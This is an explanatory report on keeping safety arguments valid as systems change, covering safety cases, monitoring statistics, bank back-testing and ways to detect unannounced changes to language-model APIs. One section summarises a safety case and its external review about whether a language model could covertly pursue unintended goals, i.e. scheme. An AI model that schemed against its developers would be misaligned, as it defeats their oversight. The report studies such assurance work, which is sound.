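Formal verification can show that a network meets a requirement for every input in a defined range, not only for the inputs tested. For example, a proof might show that a classifier's answer for an image stays the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than a small amount. Incremental verification reuses work from such a proof after the network changes.

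In the simplest case, the old proof leaves a margin. Suppose it shows that the right answer always scores at least 2.0 points more than any other, and a second calculation shows that the update changes every score by at most 0.4. The right answer could lose 0.4 and another could gain 0.4, so the lead is still at least 1.2 and the conclusion holds. If scores could change by 1.5, the lead might disappear and the engineers would need a new proof.

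Other methods reuse the structure of the old proof. A verifier calculates the range of possible outputs for the whole set of inputs. If that range is too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a particular neuron is active, and continues until it has settled every case. After a small update, the same splits are often still useful. The verifier starts from them but rechecks each case with the new weights, so the new proof doesn't depend on the old conclusion. After a large update, the verifier may have to find new splits.

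IVAN, a tool that researchers at the University of Illinois published in 2023, works this way. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for small image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only 300 hidden neurons each. Other verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually check only small alterations to one image at a time. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, so these proofs are more practical for small components.

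The engineers must also state the requirement mathematically, which they can do for a limit on brightness but not for the appearance of a runway. A proof can show that small alterations to 1,000 photographs don't change the network's answers much, but it doesn't cover a snowy runway that looks different from all of them.

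## How do safety engineers keep a safety argument up to date?

A test result, a failure rate or a proof supports only part of the conclusion that a system is safe. Engineers combine such evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before they can enter service. A safety case contains claims, the evidence for them, the reasoning that connects the two, and the assumptions behind that reasoning. If the engineers have written all of this down, then when a fact changes they can look up what depends on it.

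### A robot crossing the road

Suppose a company wants its delivery robots to cross roads in a town. With invented figures, its safety case might look like this:

- Claim 1: The robot is acceptably safe when it crosses roads in the town.
  - Claim 2: The robot detects approaching vehicles at least 80 metres away. Evidence: trials on a test track.
  - Claim 3: A vehicle 80 metres away takes longer to arrive than the robot takes to cross. Evidence: measured crossings, none longer than 5 seconds. Assumption: no vehicle travels faster than 50 km/h.
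  - Claim 4: If the robot breaks down in the road, a remote operator can stop the traffic in time. Evidence: drills.

The company argues that a vehicle can hit the robot only if the robot overlooks it, has too little time or gets stuck, so claim 1 follows from the other three.

At 50 km/h a vehicle covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, which leaves the robot 0.8 seconds to spare. If the council raises the speed limit to 60 km/h, the vehicle arrives in 4.8 seconds. The assumption is then false, so claim 3 fails, and claim 1 fails with it, even though the robot has not changed and the measurements of its detection range and crossing time are still valid.

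Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* sets out rules for tracing such effects. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads to the claim it supports and then to the claims above. Doubt about an assumption also spreads downwards, because lower claims inherit the assumptions of the claims they support. If the company had attached the speed limit to claim 1, as part of the robot's operating conditions, its engineers would also have to reconsider claims 2 and 4. They might then notice that every vehicle in the track trials drove at 50 km/h or less.

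The rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify everything a change could affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the consequences of a change.

The engineers can repair the argument by weakening the requirement, restricting the conditions of use or finding more evidence. The company could keep its robots off the faster roads, or show that they detect vehicles 100 metres away, which would give them 6 seconds. But a more sensitive detector might react to shadows and leave robots standing in the road, so the engineers would have to trace the effects of the repair as well.

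A doubt about one part of a safety argument does not always undermine its main claim. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system must respond within 5 seconds. Engineers have calculated a worst case of 2.7 seconds with an analysis program and measured 2.4 seconds in tests. They then discover a flaw in the program. The test result is still well under 5 seconds, so the main claim still holds, but with weaker evidence until they repeat the calculation. Kelly and McDermid therefore advise engineers to build in safety margins and independent kinds of evidence. Independence is harder to achieve for a learned system, because retraining can put all the test results in doubt at once.

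The tracing can begin only when somebody notices that an assumption has failed. Kelly and McDermid describe how train drivers may hear a warning buzzer so often that they start to cancel it by reflex. This breaks the safety case's assumption that drivers will respond to the buzzer, but no engineer has changed anything that would prompt a review.

### Monitoring the argument

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a traditional view that a safety argument was invalid to begin with if it needs updating after the system enters service. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) had already proposed treating revision as normal. It suggested connecting the monitoring of a system in operation to the argument, so that a measurement can prompt a change to a particular claim. Software can make some of these changes, while others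 become tasks for an engineer. Picardi and colleagues' proposal for transfer assurance uses monitors in a similar way.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires this monitoring through safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measured quantity and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the engineers have found a flaw in the safety case even if nobody has been hurt.

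*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions, from leading indicators, which are meant to give warning before a loss. For the delivery robots, a leading indicator might be the share of vehicles travelling faster than 50 km/h, or the shortest time between a robot leaving the road and a vehicle passing. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires makers to record which product version the data came from and to consider whether a software update calls for different indicators.

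A violated indicator shows that a claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within its limits. For instance, the robots could not count the vehicles they failed to detect, so the company would need another source of data for claim 2, such as roadside cameras. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their "meta-SPIs" records any loss that occurs without a violation lower in the safety case, which would reveal a gap in the indicators, but only after the loss had occurred.

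### Drift from an approved risk level

Operators may also relax a safeguard to get more work done, find that nothing bad happens, and relax it further. Safety researchers call this practical drift. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, try to measure how far this drift has moved a system from the risk level the authority approved.

In Denney and Pai's hypothetical example, an aircraft taxis along a wet runway at dusk, and a neural network estimates its position from camera images. If the centreline markings are hidden, the system should stop relying on the network before the aircraft strays too far. This safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). After deployment, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so that the aircraft spends less time on the runway. The safeguard now fails the original requirement in 4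 of 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai still use the original requirement because a relaxed one would hide the effect of the change.

They combine the old and new results to estimate how often the safeguard works:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%.

They update the estimated chance of hidden markings in the same way, from 5% to 6.7%. In a model of how these events lead to an accident, the probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway then rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or about 1.49 times the approved level. The official risk category is still "low", so a regulator who looked only at the category would see no change. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, 15 times the approved level and over the permitted limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

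The calculation shows how several tolerable changes can add up, but it reacts slowly. If the markings were hidden only 5% of the time, the chance of finding them hidden in four or more of ten operations would be about 1 in 1,000. Finding them hidden in four of ten therefore strongly suggests that conditions have changed, yet it raises the estimate only to 6.7% because the earlier data count as 200 observations. The indicator that Denney and Pai attach to the safeguard reacts too readily. It allows two failures in ten operations, so a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would violate it in 47% of ten-operation runs.

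### Finding the evidence that a change invalidates

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and an engineer planning a change may not know which to check. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, attach searchable tags to each piece of evidence and each assumption. Where they can, they also turn these items into measurements or logical formulas, so that a computer can check whether they still hold.

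They illustrate this with a driverless factory vehicle that uses a neural network to decide when to brake. If the network sees an object that isn't there, the vehicle stops for no reason and another vehicle might hit it from behind. The safety case treats such false alarms as harmless because the vehicle behind keeps its distance. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

if d(t) ≥ b and the vehicle brakes at time t because of a false alarm, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + s.

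Here *d* is the distance to the vehicle behind, *b* is the longest distance that vehicle needs to brake, and *s* is the time the front vehicle needs to stop. The tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive".

Suppose the vehicles move to another factory, where the vehicles behind travel at 2 metres per second instead of 1.5. An engineer searches for "braking distance" and finds this assumption. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² (invented figures), *b* rises from 1.5 to 2.3 metres. If the factory's rules require a gap of only 2 metres, false alarms are no longer harmless.

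The engineer has to check the condition d(t) ≥ b separately, because the logical statement "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A program that evaluated only the whole formula could report that the formula still held in the new factory, where the vehicles follow too closely.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of repair. If all the evidence remains valid, the engineers only update the stored figures. If some is no longer valid, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the system now does a different kind of task, such as labelling every pixel instead of detecting objects, people may have to rewrite the argument. The team built a prototype that marks invalid evidence in red, but did not measure how often a search misses something. A search will miss any assumption that nobody wrote down or tagged.

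### Evidence that expires

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues called for research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. Two proposals from 2026 offer partial answers.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reusable argument, called the "continuous-evolution pattern", for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer has to show that they followed a formal change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the previous one on safety tests, that the safety performance indicators are within limits set beforehand, and that someone has approved the revised safety case.

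This is a useful checklist, but its test for "no statistically significant degradation" is a "no detected harm" rule, and comparing each version only with the previous one allows bio-creep. Developers could add a fixed reference version and a non-inferiority margin, which Lee and colleagues use in another of their patterns. The paper's case study, on government tenders, applies that other pattern, so it doesn't test the continuous-evolution pattern.

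Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposed in November that every piece of evidence should have a review date and a list of the components it depends on, with an expiry date where appropriate. The entry also records the exact configuration that the developers tested, including the model, prompts, tools and permissions. When a component changes, a table determines what happens to the evidence:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
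|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

Srivastava applies the table to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A separate server control that blocks refunds above a limit stopped all 60 forced attempts in a test. This evidence depends critically on both the control and the language model. If the company replaces the model, the evidence becomes invalid, the claim goes back to "unresolved", and the person who authorised the agent must review that decision. Evidence that customers can't see each other's accounts needs a retest, while evidence from a drill that doesn't involve the model stays valid. Evidence marked for retesting can support the existing authorisation until a set deadline, but not an expansion of the agent's powers.

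This seems more practical than redoing everything after every change. But someone has to classify each change as a patch, minor or major before testing it, which is hard for a learned system, as the runway detector showed. Small changes can also accumulate. A system patched every week would be reviewed many times, but wouldn't have to be retested until its evidence expired. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and suggests that companies set a limit on cumulative change. Nobody has yet validated the framework on a real system.

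### When AI developers reassess a model

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) when used inside the company. Barrett and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the document did not define the system clearly. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

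The safety case was meant to cover "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but it gave no measurable criteria for deciding when it no longer held. Barrett and colleagues recommend tying validity to a model version, a deployment context and capability thresholds. They would also require reassessment after model updates, jumps in capability, changes in how people use the system, or new information about threats. Reassessment matters all the more because the argument depends on the model lacking some abilities that the developer is trying to improve. A better understanding of its own situation, for example, makes a model more useful as an agent but might also help it to scheme.

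The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have kept more precise definitions internally. They also couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

Some AI developers' general safety frameworks set conditions that trigger new tests. Examples are the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also sets such conditions.

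| Document | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a large advance in agents, a change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
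| Anthropic, May 2025 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods, since the last full assessment |
| EU code, July 2025 | A material change in capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, or new findings that undermine earlier tests, plus an update at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |

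The companies' triggers mostly concern what the model can do. Under the EU code, an incident or a new finding can also prompt a reassessment, even if the model is unchanged. If the developer plans a change that would undermine its earlier justification, it has to update its report before release.

Most of these triggers depend on words such as "material" and "meaningful", so the developer has to judge whether one applies. Anthropic's figures were easier to check. They were also measured from the last full assessment, so a series of small updates would eventually trigger a new one. But effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 around regular risk reports.

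### Warnings from critical systems

Robin Bloomfield, who also worked on the DeepMind review, and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they warn that AI developers often define the system too narrowly. Harm depends on where and how people use a model, so assessing the model alone misses many hazards. The system also includes the means of distributing updates. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

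They also report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers overlooked a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers did not adequately address the failure of a single sensor. If the same holds for AI, rerunning the old tests after every update will miss the most serious problems unless somebody also reconsiders the hazards and requirements behind them.

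Applying everyday methods more diligently doesn't make them adequate for critical systems. The most critical aircraft functions may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure for each version. Aircraft engineers rely instead on a detailed understanding of how their software works, which nobody has for large neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby say that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and similar tests give only very low confidence.

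They nevertheless want developers to update safety cases frequently, because capabilities and knowledge of the risks change quickly. Research projects funded by the US defence agency DARPA have shown that software can feed new test results into a safety case, although some of these tools are immature.

### Arguments written to persuade

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

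Frequent updating could make this worse. One permitted repair to a damaged argument is to weaken the requirement. A company that does this whenever an indicator crosses its threshold will always have a complete and current safety case, but the level of safety it claims will keep falling.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should make the search for doubts part of the method. Engineers record each doubt as a "defeater" attached to a particular claim, and must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk before they finish the case. Others write counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. Engineers also have to ask whether the evidence favours their claim over its opposite, because passing a test is not evidence of safety if a dangerous model would pass it as easily as a safe one.

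Defeaters are also useful for maintenance, because a doubt that engineers refute today may become reasonable next year. In the robot example, "drivers might exceed 50 km/h" would be an obvious defeater for claim 3, and the company could turn it into an indicator. The method still depends on people willing to raise awkward doubts, so independent reviewers are probably as important as the notation. Reviewers would also need to see earlier versions of the case to notice whether the requirements had weakened.

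### Do maintained safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little evidence for safety cases, considering how many industries require them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* (2020) that proponents have justified safety cases with theories of argument and plausible, common-sense reasoning.

It is hard to tell from accident records whether safety cases prevent accidents, because they are often introduced alongside other reforms. After 167 people died in the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, Britain made offshore operators write safety cases, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. Any later fall in accidents could be due to either change or to better equipment.

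Engineers have even less experience with continuously updated safety cases. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications are still scarce. A feasible first study would take past accidents, reconstruct the safety case as it stood before each one, and check whether a monitored assumption would have failed early enough for someone to act.

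## How do statisticians and banks tell a real change from noise?

The indicators in a safety case can cross their thresholds by chance. Suppose a team tracks 20 measures of a model's performance, tests each one weekly, and investigates any result that an unchanged system would produce less than 5% of the time. If nothing changes, the team can expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week. After a year, the staff will probably be dismissing the alarms, as the train drivers did with their warning buzzer. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the team would take longer to detect real changes.

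### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have faced this trade-off since the 1920s, when the American physicist Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart. An engineer plots a measurement at regular intervals and investigates when a point lies more than three standard deviations from the usual average. In a stable process with normally distributed measurements, this happens about once in 370 points. The team with 20 weekly measures would have a false alarm about every 18 weeks.

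A control chart of this kind judges each point separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting change. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. His cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h.

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ₀ is the usual average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long good period can't hide a later problem.

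Suppose experts check 400 of a model's answers each week. The model normally gets 10% wrong, and chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The team sets k = 0.75 and h = 7.5.

| Week | Error rate | Added to the sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.50% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.50% | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 9.25% | −1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.00% | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 12.75% | +2.00 | 3.25 |
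| 6 | 11.25% | +0.50 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 13.00% | +2.25 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 12.50% | +1.75 | 7.75 (alarm) |

No single week comes near the three-standard-deviation limit of 14.5%, but five slightly bad weeks in a row are enough for an alarm. The choice of h determines how the rule balances false alarms against delay. For a lasting rise of 1.5 points, the approximate averages are:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the rise |
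|---|---|---|
| One week above 14.5% | 740 weeks | 44 weeks |
| CUSUM with h = 6 | 340 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM with h = 7.5 | 930 weeks | 10 weeks |

These averages assume that each week's result is independent of the last. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies Page's approach to language models, points out that measurements from a stream of conversations may depend on earlier ones. If one large customer sends difficult requests for a month, the sum will rise even though the model has not changed.

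### Looking as often as you like

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing ever changes. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts an engineer to look, but a certifier who would suspend a certificate in response may want to limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't limit that chance, which keeps growing as the tests continue. An analyst who repeatedly tests the accumulated data at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm within five tests and about 25% within 20.

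Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a test that stays valid however often the analyst looks. It works like a series of bets that the model's error rate is above a permitted limit ε. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of M₀ = 1 and updates it after each case:

M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)).

z_t is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 otherwise. The stake λ_t can depend only on earlier cases. As long as the error rate stays within the limit, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the system's whole life, much as an error budget limits bad approvals over a series of updates.

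With a limit of 10% and a constant stake of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate rises to 25%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 33 cases. If it rises only to 15%, a stake of 2 is too large and the wealth tends to shrink. A stake of 0.56 would suit that smaller rise, but the wealth would typically take about 245 cases to reach 20.

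The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, sudden or gradual. But a monitor that keeps betting while the model works well loses nearly all its wealth, and has to win it back before it can detect a later problem. Timans and colleagues adjust the stake based on past results, which can reduce this loss. The CUSUM avoids the loss because it never falls below zero, but it does not have the lifetime guarantee.

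### When the right answers come late

Timans and colleagues assume that the right answer arrives after each decision. But a bank may not know for a year whether a borrower will repay, so even a sensitive monitor could raise its alarm more than a year after the change. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a hospital's model warns of sepsis and doctors treat the patient in time, the records may make the warning look like a mistake.

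A team that lacks some of the true answers can have a second model guess them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of true answers to correct those guesses. Suppose the second model judges 10,000 of a system's answers and finds 8% of them wrong. On another 200, it finds 7% wrong while experts find 11% wrong. The second model is therefore too lenient by about 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 8 + 4 = 12%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but it is less precise.

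Their monitor raises an alarm when the data show, with high statistical confidence, that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. In their experiments, its warnings were more accurate and timely than those of earlier methods that used either true answers alone or no true answers. But an average since deployment changes slowly. If a model runs for 50 weeks with 10% errors and then jumps to 20%, the average takes 13 more weeks to exceed 12%, even before allowing for uncertainty.

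A team that lacks the right answers to check a model's outputs against can still monitor its inputs, but inputs can change without affecting performance. A skin-lesion model might receive photographs from a new phone and classify them just as well as before. Large samples make alarms about harmless changes more likely. With a million cases from each of two months, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare distributions, can flag a difference of only 0.2 percentage points.

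### Two questions for each new version

*AEGIS*, published in October 2026, separates decisions about a retrained medical model from alarms about the version already in use. There are four possible decisions about the new version: approve, approve with closer monitoring, send to clinicians for review, or reject. A hospital might therefore approve the new version and receive an alarm about the old one on the same day, which would be a reason to install the update sooner.

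The researchers tried this on a sepsis model over 11 rounds. In the first six, the data came from one hospital and the system approved every version. They designed the other five to produce particular results:

- When they added patients from a second hospital, 14 of the 34 monitored inputs appeared to have shifted. The system approved the new version with closer monitoring and raised no alarm about the old one.
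- When the new version's sensitivity was 0.021 below the original's, the system sent it for clinical review.
- When they severely distorted the data of 100 patients, the system approved the new version but raised an alarm about the old one.
- After a batch of clean data, the system approved the new version.
- When they corrupted 25,000 records, sensitivity fell to 0.428. The system rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one.

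These results show that the decision rules work as intended, but give little evidence of how well the system would handle unplanned changes. A drop of 0.021 in sensitivity could be ordinary variation from retraining. Sensitivity had risen by 0.022 between the first two rounds, when the only change was retraining with more data from the same hospital.

A second trial, on software that outlines brain tumours, used real differences between groups of patients. Its alarm went off whenever a batch of new scans scored lower than the previous batch. In one round, the average score fell from 0.748 to 0.745, although individual patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3. In a stable system, a new batch will score lower than the last about half the time, so this rule would produce many false alarms.

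The most informative test compared ordinary batches of patients from the first hospital with batches from the second. The monitor gives each batch a drift score based on how many inputs have shifted. The AUC is the chance that a batch from the second hospital scores higher than one from the first.

| Patients per batch | AUC | Batches from the second hospital flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
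| 50 | 0.99 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

With batches of 100 patients, the scores separated the hospitals perfectly, yet none of the batches reached the warning threshold of 0.30. A unit that admits 100 patients a month would wait about five months for a reliable warning, or need a lower threshold for small batches. The monitor flagged none of the 100 batches from the first hospital at any size. By the 3/*n* rule, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, and perhaps higher because the researchers drew the batches repeatedly from the same patients.

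This score measures only shifts in the inputs, one at a time, so it would miss a change in how two inputs relate to each other or in how the inputs relate to sepsis.

### Green, amber and red

Bank supervisors have used graded responses to doubtful models since the 1990s. Each day, a large bank estimates a trading loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of an international standard that national authorities adopt, the bank back-tests its model by comparing these daily estimates with its actual results over the past 250 trading days. A sound model should have about 2.5 breaches, or days when the loss exceeds the estimate.

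The number of breaches determines the response. The bank must hold capital against its trading risks, and its supervisor sets the amount using a multiplier:

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Usually none |
| Amber (or yellow) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | Higher capital requirement, and questions about the model |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Automatic increase, or a ban on using the model |

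If breaches are independent, the chance of exactly *j* of them with a sound model is

P(j) = C(250, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(250−j),

where C(250, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* days out of 250. Adding up the chances for 0 to 4 gives 89.2%, so a sound model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also gives the probabilities for models that underestimate losses:

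| True share of days with a breach | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model whose breach rate is twice what it should be stays in the green zone 44% of the time. Lowering the limit would catch more bad models but also penalise more of the sound ones. The Committee rejected a single threshold because none would keep both errors low.

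The amber zone limits the harm from mistakes. Over ten separate years, a sound model has about a 68% chance of leaving green at least once, and it would be intolerable for the bank to lose its approval each time. Instead, the bank holds more capital for a while. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the estimate covers 98% of days. If losses followed a normal distribution, raising the estimate by about 13% would restore 99% coverage, so the multiplier rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70.

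Banks must also document and explain every breach. They count breaches twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had by keeping the previous day's positions. This helps separate a faulty model from a change in trading. The higher count determines the zone. A day with missing data counts as a breach, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out data.

An AI certificate could work similarly. In an amber zone, a hospital might keep using a diagnostic model but have a second doctor check its negative results. However, the bank rules depend on finding out the right answer every day, which is rarely possible with AI systems. They also assume that breaches are independent, but real ones tend to cluster in a crisis, when one bad fortnight can move a bank from green to red.

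### What American bank supervisors ask for in 2026

Back-testing applies to trading models, but banks also use models to approve loans, detect fraud and value property. From 2011, American supervisors asked banks in their guidance to review each model at least once a year. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that they also withdrew older guidance on credit-scoring models.

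The new text sets no interval for revalidation. A bank would normally validate a model before first using it, then decide when to revalidate it based on the model's purpose, how often and how much it changes, and the available data. In the meantime, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected when its products, customers or markets change. If performance moves outside the bank's own limits, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

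The guidance does not strictly require any of this. It says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. This flexibility is useful because no single revalidation interval fits every model, but it places few obligations on a bank that would rather not revalidate.

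The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model the bank rents to answer customers' questions, even though the supplier may change the language model more often. The regulators let banks choose their own controls for the excluded systems.

### Has the model behind the interface changed?

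A company that rents a language model through an API usually sees only the replies, so it may not notice when the supplier retrains the model, compresses it to save money or moves it to different hardware. The supplier can miss faults too. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

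Rerunning a large set of test questions every hour would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect change. *You've Changed* (2025) uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to compare samples of text generated on different dates. More recent methods need only very short answers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token (a word or part of a word). Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even if the model stays the same, so the method compares their averages over two periods. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions and $146 for an earlier method of comparing texts. It was also more sensitive than either, and could detect a single step of further training.

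The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where suppliers offer a model) for over four months. Testing each one hourly at the 5% level would give about 227 false alarms a day. They therefore reported a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. None of the suppliers they contacted confirmed a change, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were real.

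Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers' models, returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a method called B3IT that needs only the replies. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Language models have a "temperature" setting, T, that controls how randomly they choose, and the odds between two tokens with scores a and b are

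P(a) / P(b) = exp((a − b) / T).

At a sampling temperature of 1, a small update that raises one token's score by 0.05 changes a 50:50 tie to about 51:49, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update changes the tie to more than 99:1. If a prompt used to produce two different answers and now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed.

B3IT costs about $2.20 a year for hourly checks and achieved an AUC of 0.9 at telling altered models from unaltered ones. The closest rival that also used only replies reached 0.88 for $67. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, B3IT found lasting changes on eight. One supplier, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many weights.

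Two other methods use more requests:

| Method | Requests per check | Cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Not published | Detected a new model, version, compression or serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Distributional fingerprinting | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for the four models in its cost study |

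*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a tool that accumulates evidence from repeated checks using statistics closely related to the betting method. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the supplier Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. In November it had flagged a change at nearly every check of another supplier's copy of the Kimi K2 model, while the copy run by the model's developer stayed stable. Customers of that other supplier couldn't use such an alarm to decide when to retest, because it would go off almost every time.

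*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses distributional fingerprinting, which involves repeatedly asking a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. The method compares the answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source, and it distinguished 16 current models, including closely related ones. But changing the instructions around a question can also change the choices. After a major change of settings for GPT-6 Sol, every check wrongly suggested that it was a different model.

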